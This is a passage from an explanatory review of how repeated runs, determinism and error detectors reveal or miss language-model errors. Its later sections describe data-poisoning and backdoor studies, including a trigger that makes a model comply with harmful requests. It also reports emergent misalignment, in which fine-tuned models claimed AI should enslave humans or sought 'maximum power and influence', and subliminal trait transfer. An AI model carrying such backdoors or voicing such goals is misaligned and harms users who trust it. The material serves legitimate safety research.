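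Determinism can let auditors establish where a result came from. Hatta (2026), in *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft*, argues that nobody can audit a model with a trillion weights by reading it, so the only way to audit it is to check that the inputs a developer declares produce the outputs it claims. Hatta wants AI developers to adopt reproducible builds, a practice from open-source software in which anyone can rebuild a program from its published source and get a bit-for-bit identical copy. A mismatch would reveal that somebody had tampered with the model or described its training falsely. A model trained on mislabelled data would still pass if the developer had declared that data, but the audit would confirm that this was the data to inspect.

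Determinism can also stabilise training. In reinforcement learning, a model writes answers, a program scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Usually one piece of software writes the answers and another adjusts the weights. If the two round numbers differently, they assign different probabilities to the same words, and the training software in effect learns from a slightly different model's answers. Thinking Machines Lab tested this by training a model on mathematics problems. The reward collapsed partway through when the researchers left the mismatch alone. Training ran smoothly when they made the two calculations match to the last bit, but also when they only added a statistical correction, so determinism is not the only remedy. vLLM's *No More Train-Inference Mismatch* describes an open-source version of the exact match on a small Qwen model. Smooth training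 means only that the model learns to earn the reward, even if the reward measures the wrong thing.

The argument for repeatability is strongest in fields such as aviation and nuclear control, where regulators approve software before it is used. They rely partly on tests, and a passed test is weak evidence of later behaviour unless the software will respond the same way in the same situation. Yet repeatability can weaken another safeguard. If an aircraft carries three identical computers so that two can outvote a faulty one, the vote protects against a broken chip but not against a mistake in the program, because all three will produce the same error.

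### The case against a single fixed answer

Joshi and colleagues, by contrast, object to making identical outputs the normal goal, though they accept that such outputs are very useful for debugging, regression tests and some audits. They argue that a language model assigns probabilities to many possible answers, so a system that shows only one hides how uncertain the model is. It also hides the alternative lines of reasoning that a majority vote needs, and makes safety tests too optimistic because rare dangerous answers never appear.

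Testing only at temperature zero can miss dangerous answers that users will receive. Suppose a prompt produces a dangerous answer 1% of the time at the temperature a company uses in its product. A tester who runs the prompt at temperature zero sees the same harmless answer every time, but if users send the prompt a million times, about 10,000 of the answers will be dangerous. Sampling 300 answers at the product's temperature would have given the tester a 95% chance of seeing the dangerous answer at least once.

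Running the product at temperature zero as well would remove the dangerous answer to that exact prompt. But users phrase things differently, and Joshi and colleagues report that models which look perfectly reliable on standard prompts often fail when someone rewords or reorders them. They add that once an attacker finds a prompt that defeats a deterministic system's safeguards, it will work every time. The essay *Deterministic, But Not Reliable* suggests that users are less likely to notice an ordinary error if it appears on every run instead of coming and going, because it can pass for normal behaviour.

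Much of this criticism applies to temperature zero rather than to determinism. Joshi and colleagues' strictest kind of determinism, bitwise determinism, requires "no sampling", but sampling with a fixed seed can be deterministic too. In *The Token Not Taken*, Hydari and Iqbal (2026) compare seeded sampling to a Monte Carlo simulation, which uses random numbers to explore many possible outcomes but can be replayed exactly from its seed.

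In SGLang's method, as Gond and colleagues describe it, the program uses the seed to generate a random-looking number for each candidate word, adds it to the word's score and picks the word with the highest total. The numbers follow the Gumbel distribution, which ensures that over many seeds the program picks each word in proportion to its probability. In the car wash example from the first section, "walk" had a score of 2 and "drive" a score of 1. If one seed adds −0.19 to "walk" and 1.50 to "drive", the totals are 1.81 and 2.50, and the model outputs "drive", as it will whenever someone uses that seed. At a temperature of 1, a developer who tried 100 seeds would get "walk" about 73 times and "drive" about 27 times, and could replay any of those answers later.

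Fixing the seed is not enough, because a change in batch size can still change the output when the choice between tokens is close. Current software can fix the seed and remove the effect of batch size. The vLLM documentation demonstrates its batch-invariant mode at a temperature of 0.7 with a fixed seed. Zhao and colleagues tested CORUN at a temperature of 0.6 by running 32 prompts on each of three models, first singly and then in a batch. Every pair of outputs matched, though the answers were no more than eight tokens long.

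Seeded sampling therefore meets the objection that determinism must hide a model's range of answers. The advice to draw many samples still holds, because a single seed reveals no more about that range than temperature zero does, but determinism lets developers reproduce any alarming samples. Seeds also give developers little control over agents that act in the outside world. Hydari and Iqbal note that a seed cannot keep a web page unchanged or prevent a service from timing out, so repeating an agent's whole run also requires recording what its tools returned.

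### What the engineers compared

None of these tests of determinism compared a model's answers with the facts. Thinking Machines Lab counted how many different texts the model wrote about Feynman. Zhao and colleagues compared the tokens and their probabilities when a prompt ran alone and in a batch. Gond and colleagues called their reference answers "ground truth", but these were what the model wrote when it handled one request at a time.

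Those were the right comparisons because the engineers wanted to know whether server traffic affected the output. But the comparisons didn't measure accuracy, so a model that wrongly told everyone to walk to the car wash would pass if it used the same words each time.

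## Repeated-run studies: how often models give the same wrong answer

Researchers can measure how far to trust a consistent answer by asking a model the same questions many times and checking its answers against a key. Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues (2025) did this in *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* with 12 openly available models and MMLU-Redux, a general-knowledge test with four options per question. They asked each model every question ten times and called it consistent on a question if at least nine of its ten answers matched.

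The table shows three of the models at a low and a high temperature. The number in a model's name is its size, so 8B means eight billion weights. Some rows don't add up to 100% because of rounding.

| Model | Temperature | Consistent and right | Consistent and wrong | Inconsistent | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 0.3 | 58% | 22% | 21% | 64.5% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 1.0 | 43% | 7% | 50% | 61.6% |
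| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.3 | 80% | 18% | 2% | 80.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.0 | 78% | 16% | 6% | 80.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B Instruct | 0.3 | 81% | 15% | 4% | 82.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B Instruct | 1.0 | 77% | 10% | 13% | 82.3% |

For the small Llama model, agreement across runs was useful evidence that an answer was right. At a temperature of 0.3, 73% of its consistent answers were right. When its answers varied, the most common one was right only about a third of the time.

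Agreement was much less useful with the large models because they were almost always consistent. At the same temperature, Llama 3.3 70B was consistently wrong on 18% of the questions and inconsistently wrong on about 1%, so a user who threw out every inconsistent answer would have kept nearly all the errors. Mixtral 8x7B, another large model, was consistent on 99% of the questions and consistently wrong on 29%.

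Raising the temperature made agreement between runs a better sign that an answer was correct. When the temperature went from 0.3 to 1.0, Qwen's average accuracy hardly changed, but the share of its consistent answers that were correct rose from 84% to 88%, because many of its errors stopped repeating.

Results were worse on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions with five options each. BioMistral-7B, a model with extra medical training, gave consistent answers to 75% of them at a temperature of 0.3, but only 34% of those answers were right, slightly below its average accuracy of 37%. At 0.7, only 20% of its consistent answers were right, the same rate as guessing. By contrast, Bio-Medical-Llama-3-8B was right on 79% of its consistent answers at 0.7, compared with 70% on average.

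The difference between these two models fits a wider pattern. Across the models tested on MedQA at the lower temperature, the accuracy of consistent answers correlated with average accuracy at 0.91. A user therefore needs to know how good a model is at the subject before judging how far to trust its consistent answers. Even a high score may not carry over to new questions. Pinhanez and colleagues warn that the larger models may have seen the test questions during training and memorised the answers.

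### Errors that remain in larger models

The larger of the two Llama models mainly made fewer inconsistent errors. At a temperature of 0.3, the 8B model was inconsistently wrong on 14% of MMLU-Redux questions and the 70B model on 1%, while consistent errors fell only from 22% to 18%.

*Too Consistent to Detect* found a similar pattern in nine Qwen and Llama models with 1B to 72B parameters. The models answered science questions from SciQ and trivia questions from TriviaQA in their own words. A program treated two answers as equivalent if each implied the other, and an error counted as self-consistent if all 16 of a model's answers to the question shared it. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors than smaller ones, but the number of self-consistent errors stayed level or rose slightly with size.

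Part of this result may come from how errors are counted. Suppose a small model gives the same wrong answer in 12 of 16 attempts and a larger model gives it in all 16. The error has moved from the inconsistent group to the self-consistent one. A larger model could therefore correct many of the small model's self-consistent errors and still have just as many, because errors that used to be inconsistent have replaced them. Either way, repeated runs expose a smaller share of the larger model's errors.

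Whether an error counts as "self-consistent" also depends on the sampling. *Too Consistent to Detect* used a temperature of 0.5, and the small Llama model in the table was consistently wrong on 22% of questions at 0.3 but only 7% at 1.0. Even at a fixed temperature, a model that gives the same answer in 15 samples could still give a different one up to 18% of the time (at 95% confidence). Some of these errors would therefore vary with more samples or a higher temperature.

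### Semantic entropy and other ways to detect errors

Many tools for detecting errors rely on variation between answers. One of the best known is semantic entropy, which Kuhn and colleagues introduced in 2023 and Farquhar and colleagues developed in *Nature* in 2024. A program samples several answers to a question and groups them by meaning, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as one answer. It then calculates

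H = −Σ pₖ ln pₖ,

where pₖ is the share of the answers in group k. If six of ten answers mean one thing, three mean another and one means something else, H is about 0.90. If all ten mean the same thing, H is zero. A high value suggests that the model is unsure and may be wrong.

A model that gives the same answer ten times gets zero whether the answer is right or wrong. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledged this limit, according to *Too Consistent to Detect*, which set out to measure how much it matters.

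The researchers built two test sets for each of four models. Both contained the model's right answers and the same number of errors, but one set had only inconsistent errors and the other only self-consistent ones. They then tried four kinds of detector and scored each by its AUC, the chance that it rates a random wrong answer as more suspicious than a random right one. Guessing scores 0.5. The table gives the range across the four models and the two sets of questions.

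| Detector | What it uses | AUC on inconsistent errors | AUC on self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | Variation in meaning across ten samples | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Word probability | The average log-probability of the words in the answer | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
| Self-assessment | The model's reply when asked if the answer is true | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
| Probe | A small network that reads the model's internal numbers | 0.86–0.96 | 0.75–0.86 |

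The collapse of semantic entropy follows almost directly from how the researchers defined these errors. They picked errors on which repeated samples agreed, while some of the right answers varied. The errors therefore often looked more certain than the right answers, which is also why several scores fell below 0.5.

The drop in the other three detectors is more informative because none of them counts agreement between samples. Even the probe, which used the model's internal calculations, had more trouble telling a self-consistent error from a right answer. It still did much better than guessing, so those calculations contain some sign of the error. But a probe needs marked answers to learn from, and it worked less well on unfamiliar material. Its AUC on self-consistent errors was between 0.69 and 0.79 when it was trained on one set of questions and tested on the other.

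### Do different models make the same mistakes?

Adding a second model improved detection. The researchers gave it the question and the first model's answer, trained another probe on the second model's internal numbers, and combined the two probes' scores. This raised the range for self-consistent errors from 0.75–0.86 to 0.81–0.93. On Qwen2.5-7B's answers to the science questions, the model's own probe scored 0.825. The combined score was 0.845 when the second model was Llama-3.2-3B, a smaller model from another developer, and 0.879 when it was Llama-3.1-70B. With Qwen2.5-72B, a large model from the same family as Qwen2.5-7B, it was 0.869.

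The second model helps because it often fails on different questions. Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made self-consistent errors.

Other research suggests that models' errors are much more alike. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (Mancoridis and Hitzig, 2026) cites *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim and colleagues, 2025) among studies showing that leading models often make highly correlated mistakes. Hägele and colleagues cite Kim and colleagues' paper as evidence that errors become more similar as models grow larger and more capable. The errors of the nine judges in the theory section were also correlated, with an average correlation of 0.39.

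Two models' errors can have a low overlap and a high correlation, because these measure different things. Suppose model A makes self-consistent errors on 100 questions, and model B gets 70 of them right and 30 wrong. B gives A's wrong answer on 18 of those 30, but repeats it on every run for only 10. The overlap, as *Too Consistent to Detect* measures it, is 10%. A researcher who looked only at the 30 questions that both models got wrong would report 60% agreement.

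Unlike the 9.6% figure, a correlation also accounts for how often the models would fail together by chance. If B made self-consistent errors on only 4% of all questions, an overlap of 10% would be more than twice what independent errors would produce. The test format also affects how often wrong answers match. Two models that each pick a random wrong option on a four-option question will match a third of the time, but two unrelated wrong answers in free text will rarely match.

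The 9.6% also comes from a single pair of models, one five times the size of the other. It is good evidence that a second model can expose many self-consistent errors, but weak evidence about how often two leading models would share such errors.

### The "Hot Mess" study and the dispute over its measure

Hägele and colleagues measured what share of a model's error varies from run to run. They took at least 30 samples per question and split the error into bias and variance, much as in the taxi example. They divided the variance by the total error and called the result "error-incoherence". A score of 0 means the errors are the same on every run, and a score of 1 means they come entirely from variation between runs.

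The score rose as models reasoned for longer or took more actions, partly because harder questions led to longer reasoning. But the pattern also appeared within single questions. When the researchers split the answers to each question into a shorter and a longer half, the longer half had a much higher score, though the two halves were about equally accurate.

They also tested how averaging affects each kind of error. They collected 320 answers from OpenAI's o4-mini to each question in GPQA, the hard science test from the first section, and averaged them in groups of up to 32. The variance fell in inverse proportion to group size while the bias did not change, as the formula predicts.

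Their results on model size are more controversial. In the Qwen3 family, larger models had lower error-incoherence on easy questions from MMLU, a general-knowledge test. But on the hardest questions, error-incoherence tended to rise with model size, though the trend was noisy. The researchers concluded that making models larger is unlikely to eliminate erratic failures.

Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026), in *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, argue that the measure itself produces this trend. In the multiple-choice tests behind it, each sample is a single letter. Let g be the share of samples that are right and m the share taken by the most common answer. The total error is then roughly proportional to 1 − g, the squared bias to m − g and the variance to 1 − m, so

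error-incoherence ≈ (1 − m)/(1 − g).

If the most common answer is correct, m equals g and the score is about 1, no matter how rarely the model makes a mistake. Graham and colleagues showed this by running the original code on invented sets of nine answers to a three-option question.

| Right answer | First wrong option | Second wrong option | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1 | 0 | 1.000 |
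| 1 | 8 | 0 | 0.125 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 0.940 |

By this measure, a model that is right eight times out of nine is more incoherent than one that chooses at random. This makes the score a poor guide to how erratic a model is, though it makes sense as a narrower measure of whether voting would fix the errors. In the first row, a vote would almost always remove the one mistake, while in the second it would almost always confirm the wrong answer.

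A model's score over a whole test can rise even when its answers vary less. Suppose a small model always gives the same wrong answer to 30 of 100 questions, gets another 20 right 70% of the time, and always gets the rest right. On an average run it makes 36 errors, six of them from variation, so its score is 17%. A larger model always gives the same wrong answer to only five questions, gets the same 20 right 80% of the time, and always gets the rest right. It averages nine errors, four of them from variation, so its score is 44%. The larger model's score is higher because it makes 25 fewer systematic errors but only two fewer errors from variation.

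Graham and colleagues then applied four other measures to the original study's data, including how often two samples disagree and how often a model misses a question it usually gets right. On the hardest fifth of MMLU, all four were lower for the largest model than for the smallest in each of the three families they checked. This is strong evidence against the claim that larger models behave more erratically on these tests. The objection applies less to the finding about longer reasoning within a single question, because accuracy was similar in the two halves.

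In the Qwen3 family, bias fell as model size increased, and on the hardest questions it fell faster than variance. *Too Consistent to Detect* instead reports that the number of self-consistent errors stayed level as models grew, but it counts only unanimous errors and tested models that did not reason at length before answering. Larger models may well make fewer systematic errors overall while repeating the remaining ones more consistently.

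The main experiment by Graham and colleagues measured contradictions without checking whether answers were right. They asked each model 175 questions 20 times, choosing clear questions about serious or clear-cut matters so that ambiguity or indifference would not explain a change of answer. In one, a user who has drunk four beers asks if it is fine to drive home. Another model sorted the 20 replies to each question into incompatible positions. The 16 models from OpenAI and Anthropic each kept to one position on 71% to 94% of the questions. But a model that told the drinker all 20 times that it was fine to drive would count as perfectly coherent on that question.

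### Agents that always fail

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) studied longer tasks in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*. They ran 15 models as agents on 165 GAIA tasks, which involve searching the web and handling files, and on 26 airline customer-service tasks from τ-bench. Each agent attempted every task five times, at temperature zero where the provider allowed it.

The researchers propose twelve measures of reliability in four groups:

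- Consistency covers whether an agent gets the same outcome, takes similar steps and uses similar resources on each run.
- Robustness covers how well it copes with faulty tools, changed data formats and reworded instructions.
- Predictability covers whether its stated confidence matches its results.
- Safety covers how often it breaks rules, and how serious the violations are.

Outcome consistency is measured by averaging (2p − 1)² over all tasks, where p is the share of successful attempts at each task. With five attempts, a task scores 1 if all of them succeed or all fail, 0.36 if four have the same outcome, and 0.04 if only three do.

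| Successes in five attempts | p | (2p − 1)² |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 0.36 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.04 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.04 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.36 |
| 0 | 0.0 | 1.00 |

An agent that fails every task on every attempt gets a perfect score of 1. An agent that succeeds in four out of five attempts at every task gets 0.36, although most users would much prefer it. The score also wouldn't change if a faulty answer key swapped every success with a failure, because the formula gives the same result for success rates of p and 1 − p.

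Rabanser and colleagues chose this symmetry so that they could measure reliability separately from ability, and they recommend reporting reliability alongside accuracy. They also warn that a high reliability score does not show that an agent is safe or useful. A buyer who sees only the consistency score may mistake it for a measure of quality.

All 15 models had low outcome consistency, meaning that agents often failed a task on one attempt and completed it on another. Repetition would therefore expose many of their errors, unlike those of the large models on short multiple-choice questions. An agent's task involves many steps, and a small difference early on can change the later ones. This fits Hägele and colleagues' finding that errors vary more when models take more actions.

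Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models have more ways to approach a task and so vary more between runs. Small models could also score high because they fail the same tasks every time, which the formula counts as consistency.

A user would need some other warning, such as low confidence, to find tasks that an agent always fails. The researchers asked the agents to rate their confidence after each task. Recent models' ratings matched their average success rates more closely than earlier models' ratings did. But on GAIA, recent models' ratings were not noticeably better at separating successes from failures, and for some of the newest models they were worse.

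### Agreement between a model's answers and its own judgments

Developers often ask a model to check its own work, so it matters whether the model's judgment of an output agrees with what it was trying to produce. Mancoridis and Hitzig measured this kind of consistency by having models respond to their own output, rather than by rerunning identical prompts. In one of their tests, a model rewrites a multiple-choice question so that "none of the above" becomes the right answer, then has to solve the question it has written. In another, Gemini 2.5 listed several attributes of the six-yard line on a football pitch, but rejected its own list when asked to check it.

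The study applied a set of these tests to ten models and scored agreement from 0 (chance) to 1 (perfect). It then compared the scores with a collection of physician-confirmed medical mistakes by language models. For each model and medical concept, such as triage, it calculated how often the model repeated these mistakes.

Models that agreed with themselves more also repeated more of the mistakes, even after the researchers controlled for each model's accuracy on ordinary medical exam questions. A model scoring 0.1 higher on agreement had about 12% higher odds of repeating a mistake (coefficient 1.116, p = 0.036). Mancoridis and Hitzig call this the consistency dilemma because developers want models whose checks agree with their answers, but the models that agreed most were more prone to known errors.

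The association disappeared in comparisons of concepts within a single model. The coefficient fell to 0.147 (p = 0.66), so a doctor using one model could not tell from its agreement scores which medical topics to distrust.

The evidence for a dilemma is weak. The analysis has 440 data points, but they come from only ten models, which differ in developer, age and training. Any of those differences might explain why some models both answer consistently and repeat mistakes. Mancoridis and Hitzig stress that their study is observational and does not show that consistency causes errors. The result also weakened substantially when they left out one of their twelve tests, which covers right answers with incomplete reasons.

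They also warn that some models may simply tend to say yes when asked to approve something. This tendency would raise the models' agreement scores on many of the tests. It could plausibly also make them more likely to accept a bad medical answer, in which case the scores and the mistakes would have a common cause.

As a separate check, Mancoridis and Hitzig repeated 200 of the tests five times each, with no changes between runs. On average, 92.3% of the runs matched the most common verdict. They did not relate this figure to the medical mistakes, so their main result does not show that a model with more reproducible answers makes more errors.

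### What repeated runs cannot show

Repeated runs can show that an error persists but not what caused it, because different causes can produce identical outputs. A model might give the same wrong answer every time because it learned a false statement from its training data, or because its training rewarded answers people liked over true ones. It might also misread the question the same way on each run, and sometimes the answer key is wrong and the model is right.

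*Too Consistent to Detect* suggests that common misconceptions in the training data, or biases from later training on selected examples, may produce self-consistent errors. It tests neither explanation and recommends controlled experiments.

Hägele and colleagues divide bias into two parts. One is the gap between what a model does and what its training objective rewards, and the other is the gap between that objective and what the designers wanted. Repeated runs measure only the two gaps combined. To separate them, a researcher would have to judge the same outputs against both the training objective and what the designers wanted. Hägele and colleagues believe the objectives in their tasks were sound, so their results provide little evidence about models with badly chosen objectives. They worry that the second gap would come to dominate in such models, because greater ability would shrink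 the first gap and the variance but leave the second gap in place.

Variation does not rule out flawed training data either. Graham and colleagues further trained GPT-4.1 on a published set of examples whose answers contain insecure code. They then asked the retrained model 20 times who it was, and it described five incompatible identities, whereas the original model took the same position every time. The retrained model also scored 16 percentage points lower on a test of school mathematics, so general damage may account for some of its contradictions. The researchers could attribute the change to the extra training because they could compare the retrained model with the original. They could not have identified the cause by questioning the retrained model alone, however many times they repeated the questions.

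## Training experiments: how flaws in the data carry into a model's answers

To find out why a model keeps making the same mistake, researchers can train one copy on data with a planted flaw and another on data without it, then compare the two. Some planted flaws cause errors on every run, others on only some runs, and others only when the input contains a particular phrase.

### How a common falsehood becomes the likely answer

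A language model's basic objective rewards it for giving a high probability to whatever comes next in the training text. Suppose the question "Does sugar make children hyperactive?" appears many times in that text, followed by "Yes" 70% of the time and by "No", the right answer, 30% of the time. If the model gives "Yes" a probability of p, its average loss is

−0.7 ln p − 0.3 ln(1 − p).

The loss is lowest when 0.7/p equals 0.3/(1 − p), which gives p = 0.7. Training therefore pushes p towards the share of "Yes" in the text, and the formula doesn't take into account which answer is true.

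Every run after training uses the same learned probability of "Yes", about 0.7. The model outputs "Yes" in about 70% of runs at a temperature of 1, in 84% at 0.5 and in all of them at zero. Retraining with a new seed gives roughly the same probability because the text hasn't changed. Real models are more complicated because they also learn from related sentences, and developers can raise the probability of "No" by training the model further on selected examples.

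TruthfulQA, a test that Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans released in 2021, measures how often models repeat falsehoods of this kind. It has 817 questions that some people get wrong because of a misconception. The best model at the time answered 58% of them truthfully, compared with 94% for people, and the largest models generally did worst. The questions have been public for years, so newer models may have seen the answers in training, which makes a high score weaker evidence of truthfulness than it was. Researchers still use the test to check whether a change in training has made a model less truthful, as Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) did in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*.

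Current models give steady answers to such questions. Graham and colleagues asked the 16 OpenAI and Anthropic models in their study 20 factual questions, most of them about popular beliefs, such as whether goldfish have three-second memories. They asked each question in three versions, two of which added an irrelevant cue such as a tip or a threat, and sampled each version 20 times. Every model took the same position in all 60 answers to at least 17 of the questions, and half the models did so for all 20. As in their main experiment, the researchers scored whether the answers agreed with each other, not whether they were true.

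### Random and systematic label errors

Wrong labels do different kinds of damage depending on which examples are mislabelled. Suppose a developer trains a program to tell wolves from dogs using photographs of 1,000 dogs, 800 grey wolves and 200 white wolves. Two teams label the photographs, and each gets 200 labels wrong. The first team makes careless mistakes, which fall at random on a tenth of each group. The second team is careful but believes every white wolf is a dog, so it mislabels all 200 of them.

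The table assumes that the program learns the share of each label within each group and always gives the more likely answer. The new photographs contain the three groups in the same proportions.

| | Random errors | White wolves labelled as dogs |
|---|---|---|
| Labels that are wrong | 10% | 10% |
| Learned probability of "wolf" for a grey wolf | 90% | 100% |
| Learned probability of "wolf" for a white wolf | 90% | 0% |
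| New photographs classified correctly | 100% | 90% |
| Score on new photographs if the same team writes the answer key | 90% | 100% |

The random errors make the program less confident, but it still favours the right answer in every group. The program trained on the second team's labels learns a rule that gets every white wolf wrong on every run. The last row shows a problem for the developer, because the worse program scores higher on an answer key from the same team.

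If the second team had mislabelled only 60% of the white wolves, the program would still get all of them wrong, but with 40% mislabelled it would get all of them right.

Random errors can also become systematic when a group is small. If the data contains five photographs of a rare breed, and annotators mislabel 30% of all photographs at random, there is a 16% chance that at least three of the five labels are wrong. The annotators label the photographs only once, and every retraining uses those same labels. Large networks can also memorise individual wrong labels, so random errors aren't always as harmless as in the table.

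### Medical misinformation in a small share of the text

Alber, Yang and colleagues planted false medical claims in a widely used collection of training text. The US health agency AHRQ briefly summarises their 2025 *Nature Medicine* study in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025). According to the technology site TechSpot, the team chose 60 topics in general medicine, neurosurgery and medications, and used GPT-3.5 to write convincing misinformation. They replaced 0.5% or 1% of the relevant text in one field with this misinformation and trained models on the result. The models made more false claims about the targeted topics and gave more harmful answers on medical subjects that the team had not targeted.

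When the team then reduced false text to only 0.001% of the training data, over 7% of the model's answers still contained errors. Futurism's *Poison the AI Well* quotes another result from the study, in which replacing one million of 100 billion tokens (also 0.001%) with vaccine misinformation led to "a 4.8 percent increase in harmful content".

These figures are hard to interpret without knowing how often a clean model makes mistakes. If both describe the same test and 4.8% is a relative increase, a clean model was wrong nearly 7% of the time, and the planted text added about one wrong answer per 300. If 4.8% means percentage points, a clean model was wrong about 2% of the time, and the planted text added about one wrong answer per 21. The figures also don't show whether the model got the same 7% of questions wrong on every run or had a 7% chance of getting any question wrong on each run.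 Rerunning the test would expose only the second kind of error, because the answers would vary between runs.

Standard tests did not reveal the damage. The poisoned models did about as well as clean ones on all five medical benchmarks, TechSpot reports, and neither different prompts nor further training on instructions repaired them. The team had more success with an external program that picks out the medical terms in an answer and looks up the claimed relations between them in a knowledge graph, a database of verified facts. NYU Langone, the hospital system where the senior researcher works, says the program caught 91.9% of the malicious content in a simulation. That figure does not show how many true statements the program flagged by mistake.

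### Errors that need a trigger

A backdoor is another kind of planted flaw. The model behaves normally until its input contains a particular phrase, called the trigger. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) studied how many poisoned documents it takes to create a backdoor. In their main experiment, the trigger was meant to make the model write gibberish. They trained models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion weights, with 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents among the training text. They also varied the amount of clean text for the smaller models and repeated every set-up with three seeds, for a total of 72 models.

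A hundred poisoned documents were not enough to create the backdoor, but 250 were enough at every model size, even though the largest model had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016% of the largest model's. Earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed percentage of the data, which would make large models harder to poison.

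The team saw the same pattern when they fine-tuned finished models, or trained them further on a smaller set of examples. They taught Llama 3.1 8B to comply with harmful requests when the trigger was present and to refuse otherwise. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 had little effect on how often the trigger worked.

Alber and colleagues had measured false data as a share of the training set. They used 2,000 false articles for 100 billion tokens, and TechSpot quotes their estimate that a similar attack on a version of LLaMA 2 trained on 2 trillion tokens would need 40,000 articles. Both positions may be right, because the flaws differ. Ordinary text doesn't contain the trigger, so adding more of it doesn't contradict the backdoor. False claims about vaccines compete with true ones, which are more numerous in a larger collection. Souly and colleagues tested only a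 few simple behaviours and leave open whether more complex ones need more documents.

They also leave open how long a backdoor lasts. In an experiment with a trigger that switched the model from English to German, further training on clean text slowly weakened the effect. The team did not test whether backdoors survive the safety training that developers normally add before release.

### Why repeated tests can all pass

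Backdoors cause highly reproducible errors, but only when the input contains the trigger. In the German experiment, once training had established the trigger, the model switched to German almost every time the trigger appeared. It kept writing English without the trigger, even when the input contained similar phrases. Fine-tuned models with a backdoor also scored about as well on standard tests as models without one.

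Repeating ordinary inputs will not reveal such an error, because rerunning a prompt does not test a new one. Suppose one request in 100,000 triggers an error every time, and a tester can do 100,000 runs. If the tester runs 1,000 prompts 100 times each, there is only a 1% chance that any of them will trigger the error. Running 100,000 different prompts once each raises the chance to 63%. Even then, one failure would lower the overall score by just 0.001 percentage points, so the tester would have to read the individual failures to notice it.

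Random prompts will almost never find a trigger planted on purpose, because an attacker can pick a phrase that nobody else would type. Tests can miss accidental flaws in the same way. If the wolf program's test photographs include no white wolves, the program gets a perfect score on every run, but a ranger who works only with white wolves gets a wrong answer every time.

### From insecure code to harmful advice

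In February 2025, Betley and colleagues reported that a narrow flaw in the training data can affect answers on unrelated subjects. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each answered with insecure code and no warning about the security hole. On new programming requests, the model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also began giving malicious answers to ordinary questions, including violent advice and claims that AI should enslave humans. The researchers call this emergent misalignment, and they published a version with further experiments in *Nature* in January 2026.

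The researchers measured misalignment with eight open-ended questions, such as what the model would do if it ruled the world. They sampled answers at a temperature of 1, had GPT-4o rate how harmful each one was, and excluded incoherent ones. The fine-tuned GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 20% of the time, while the original never did. The rate was about 50% with the newer GPT-4.1, and weaker models showed almost no effect.

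Two control models did not become misaligned. One was trained on secure code. The other was trained on the same insecure code as the misaligned model, but with requests that explicitly asked for it, for instance to teach a class about security. This suggests that the flaw was giving insecure code to users who had not asked for it. A reviewer who read only the code could not have told the harmful dataset from the harmless one. Betley and colleagues suspect that the model learns the apparent intention behind the answers as well as their content.

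Emergent misalignment required much more flawed data than a backdoor did. *Persona features control emergent misalignment* (2025) mixed secure and insecure code and found that at least 75% of the examples had to be insecure for the effect to appear, so clean data did dilute this flaw. Other teams have produced the effect with bad medical advice, risky financial advice and examples of reward hacking.

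The 20% figure could describe a model that always answers a fifth of the questions badly, or one that answers every question badly a fifth of the time. In practice, answers vary both between questions and between repeated runs of the same question. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that misalignment was broad but uneven across questions. They could partly predict which questions would draw misaligned answers from the internal numbers the original model produced when reading them, before any fine-tuning. Some of the pattern therefore comes from the original model rather than the flawed examples.

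Graham and colleagues found the other kind of variation when they ran their test for contradictions on fine-tuned models. They summarised the results by applying the formula for semantic entropy to incompatible positions instead of meanings. Raising e to the power of the average entropy gives an effective number of positions, which is 1 if all the answers are compatible and 2 if they split evenly between two positions. The OpenAI and Anthropic models averaged about 1.06, while GPT-4.1 fine-tuned on the insecure code averaged about 2.4. When the researchers asked the fine-tuned GPT-4.1 about goals that its developers had not intended, it claimed in one answer to strive for "maximum power and influence" and in another to want to make the world a better place. It did not keep to a single position on any of the 20 factual questions about popular beliefs.

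A developer who reran this model at a normal temperature would therefore see that something had gone wrong, but could still miss the malicious answers at temperature zero.

The model's weaker mathematics might explain some of its contradictions, but other fine-tuned models contradicted themselves without scoring any lower on the mathematics test. One of these was trained on harmless-looking answers that together matched Adolf Hitler's biography. It often identified itself as Hitler, but it was just as likely to answer "Hitler" when the user asked "Who am I?" This looks more like a tendency to bring up Hitler in any context than a stable false belief about itself.

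Graham and colleagues also tried to repair the inconsistency that appeared when they fine-tuned two models on economics answers with a left-wing or right-wing slant. Mixing in an equal number of ordinary examples restored both models' consistency to the original level, though the researchers ran only a few trials. Their measure can't show whether the slant also went away.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

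Reviewers can look for false claims or insecure code in training data, but a trait can also pass from one model to another through data that contains no visible sign of it. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this effect, which they call subliminal learning, in *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*. They instructed GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, to love owls and asked it to continue lists of numbers. They discarded any reply that contained more than numbers and basic punctuation, kept 10,000 examples, and fine-tuned a fresh copy of the model, the "student", on them. The student named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, up from 12%. A student trained on numbers from a model without the owl instruction showed no such change.

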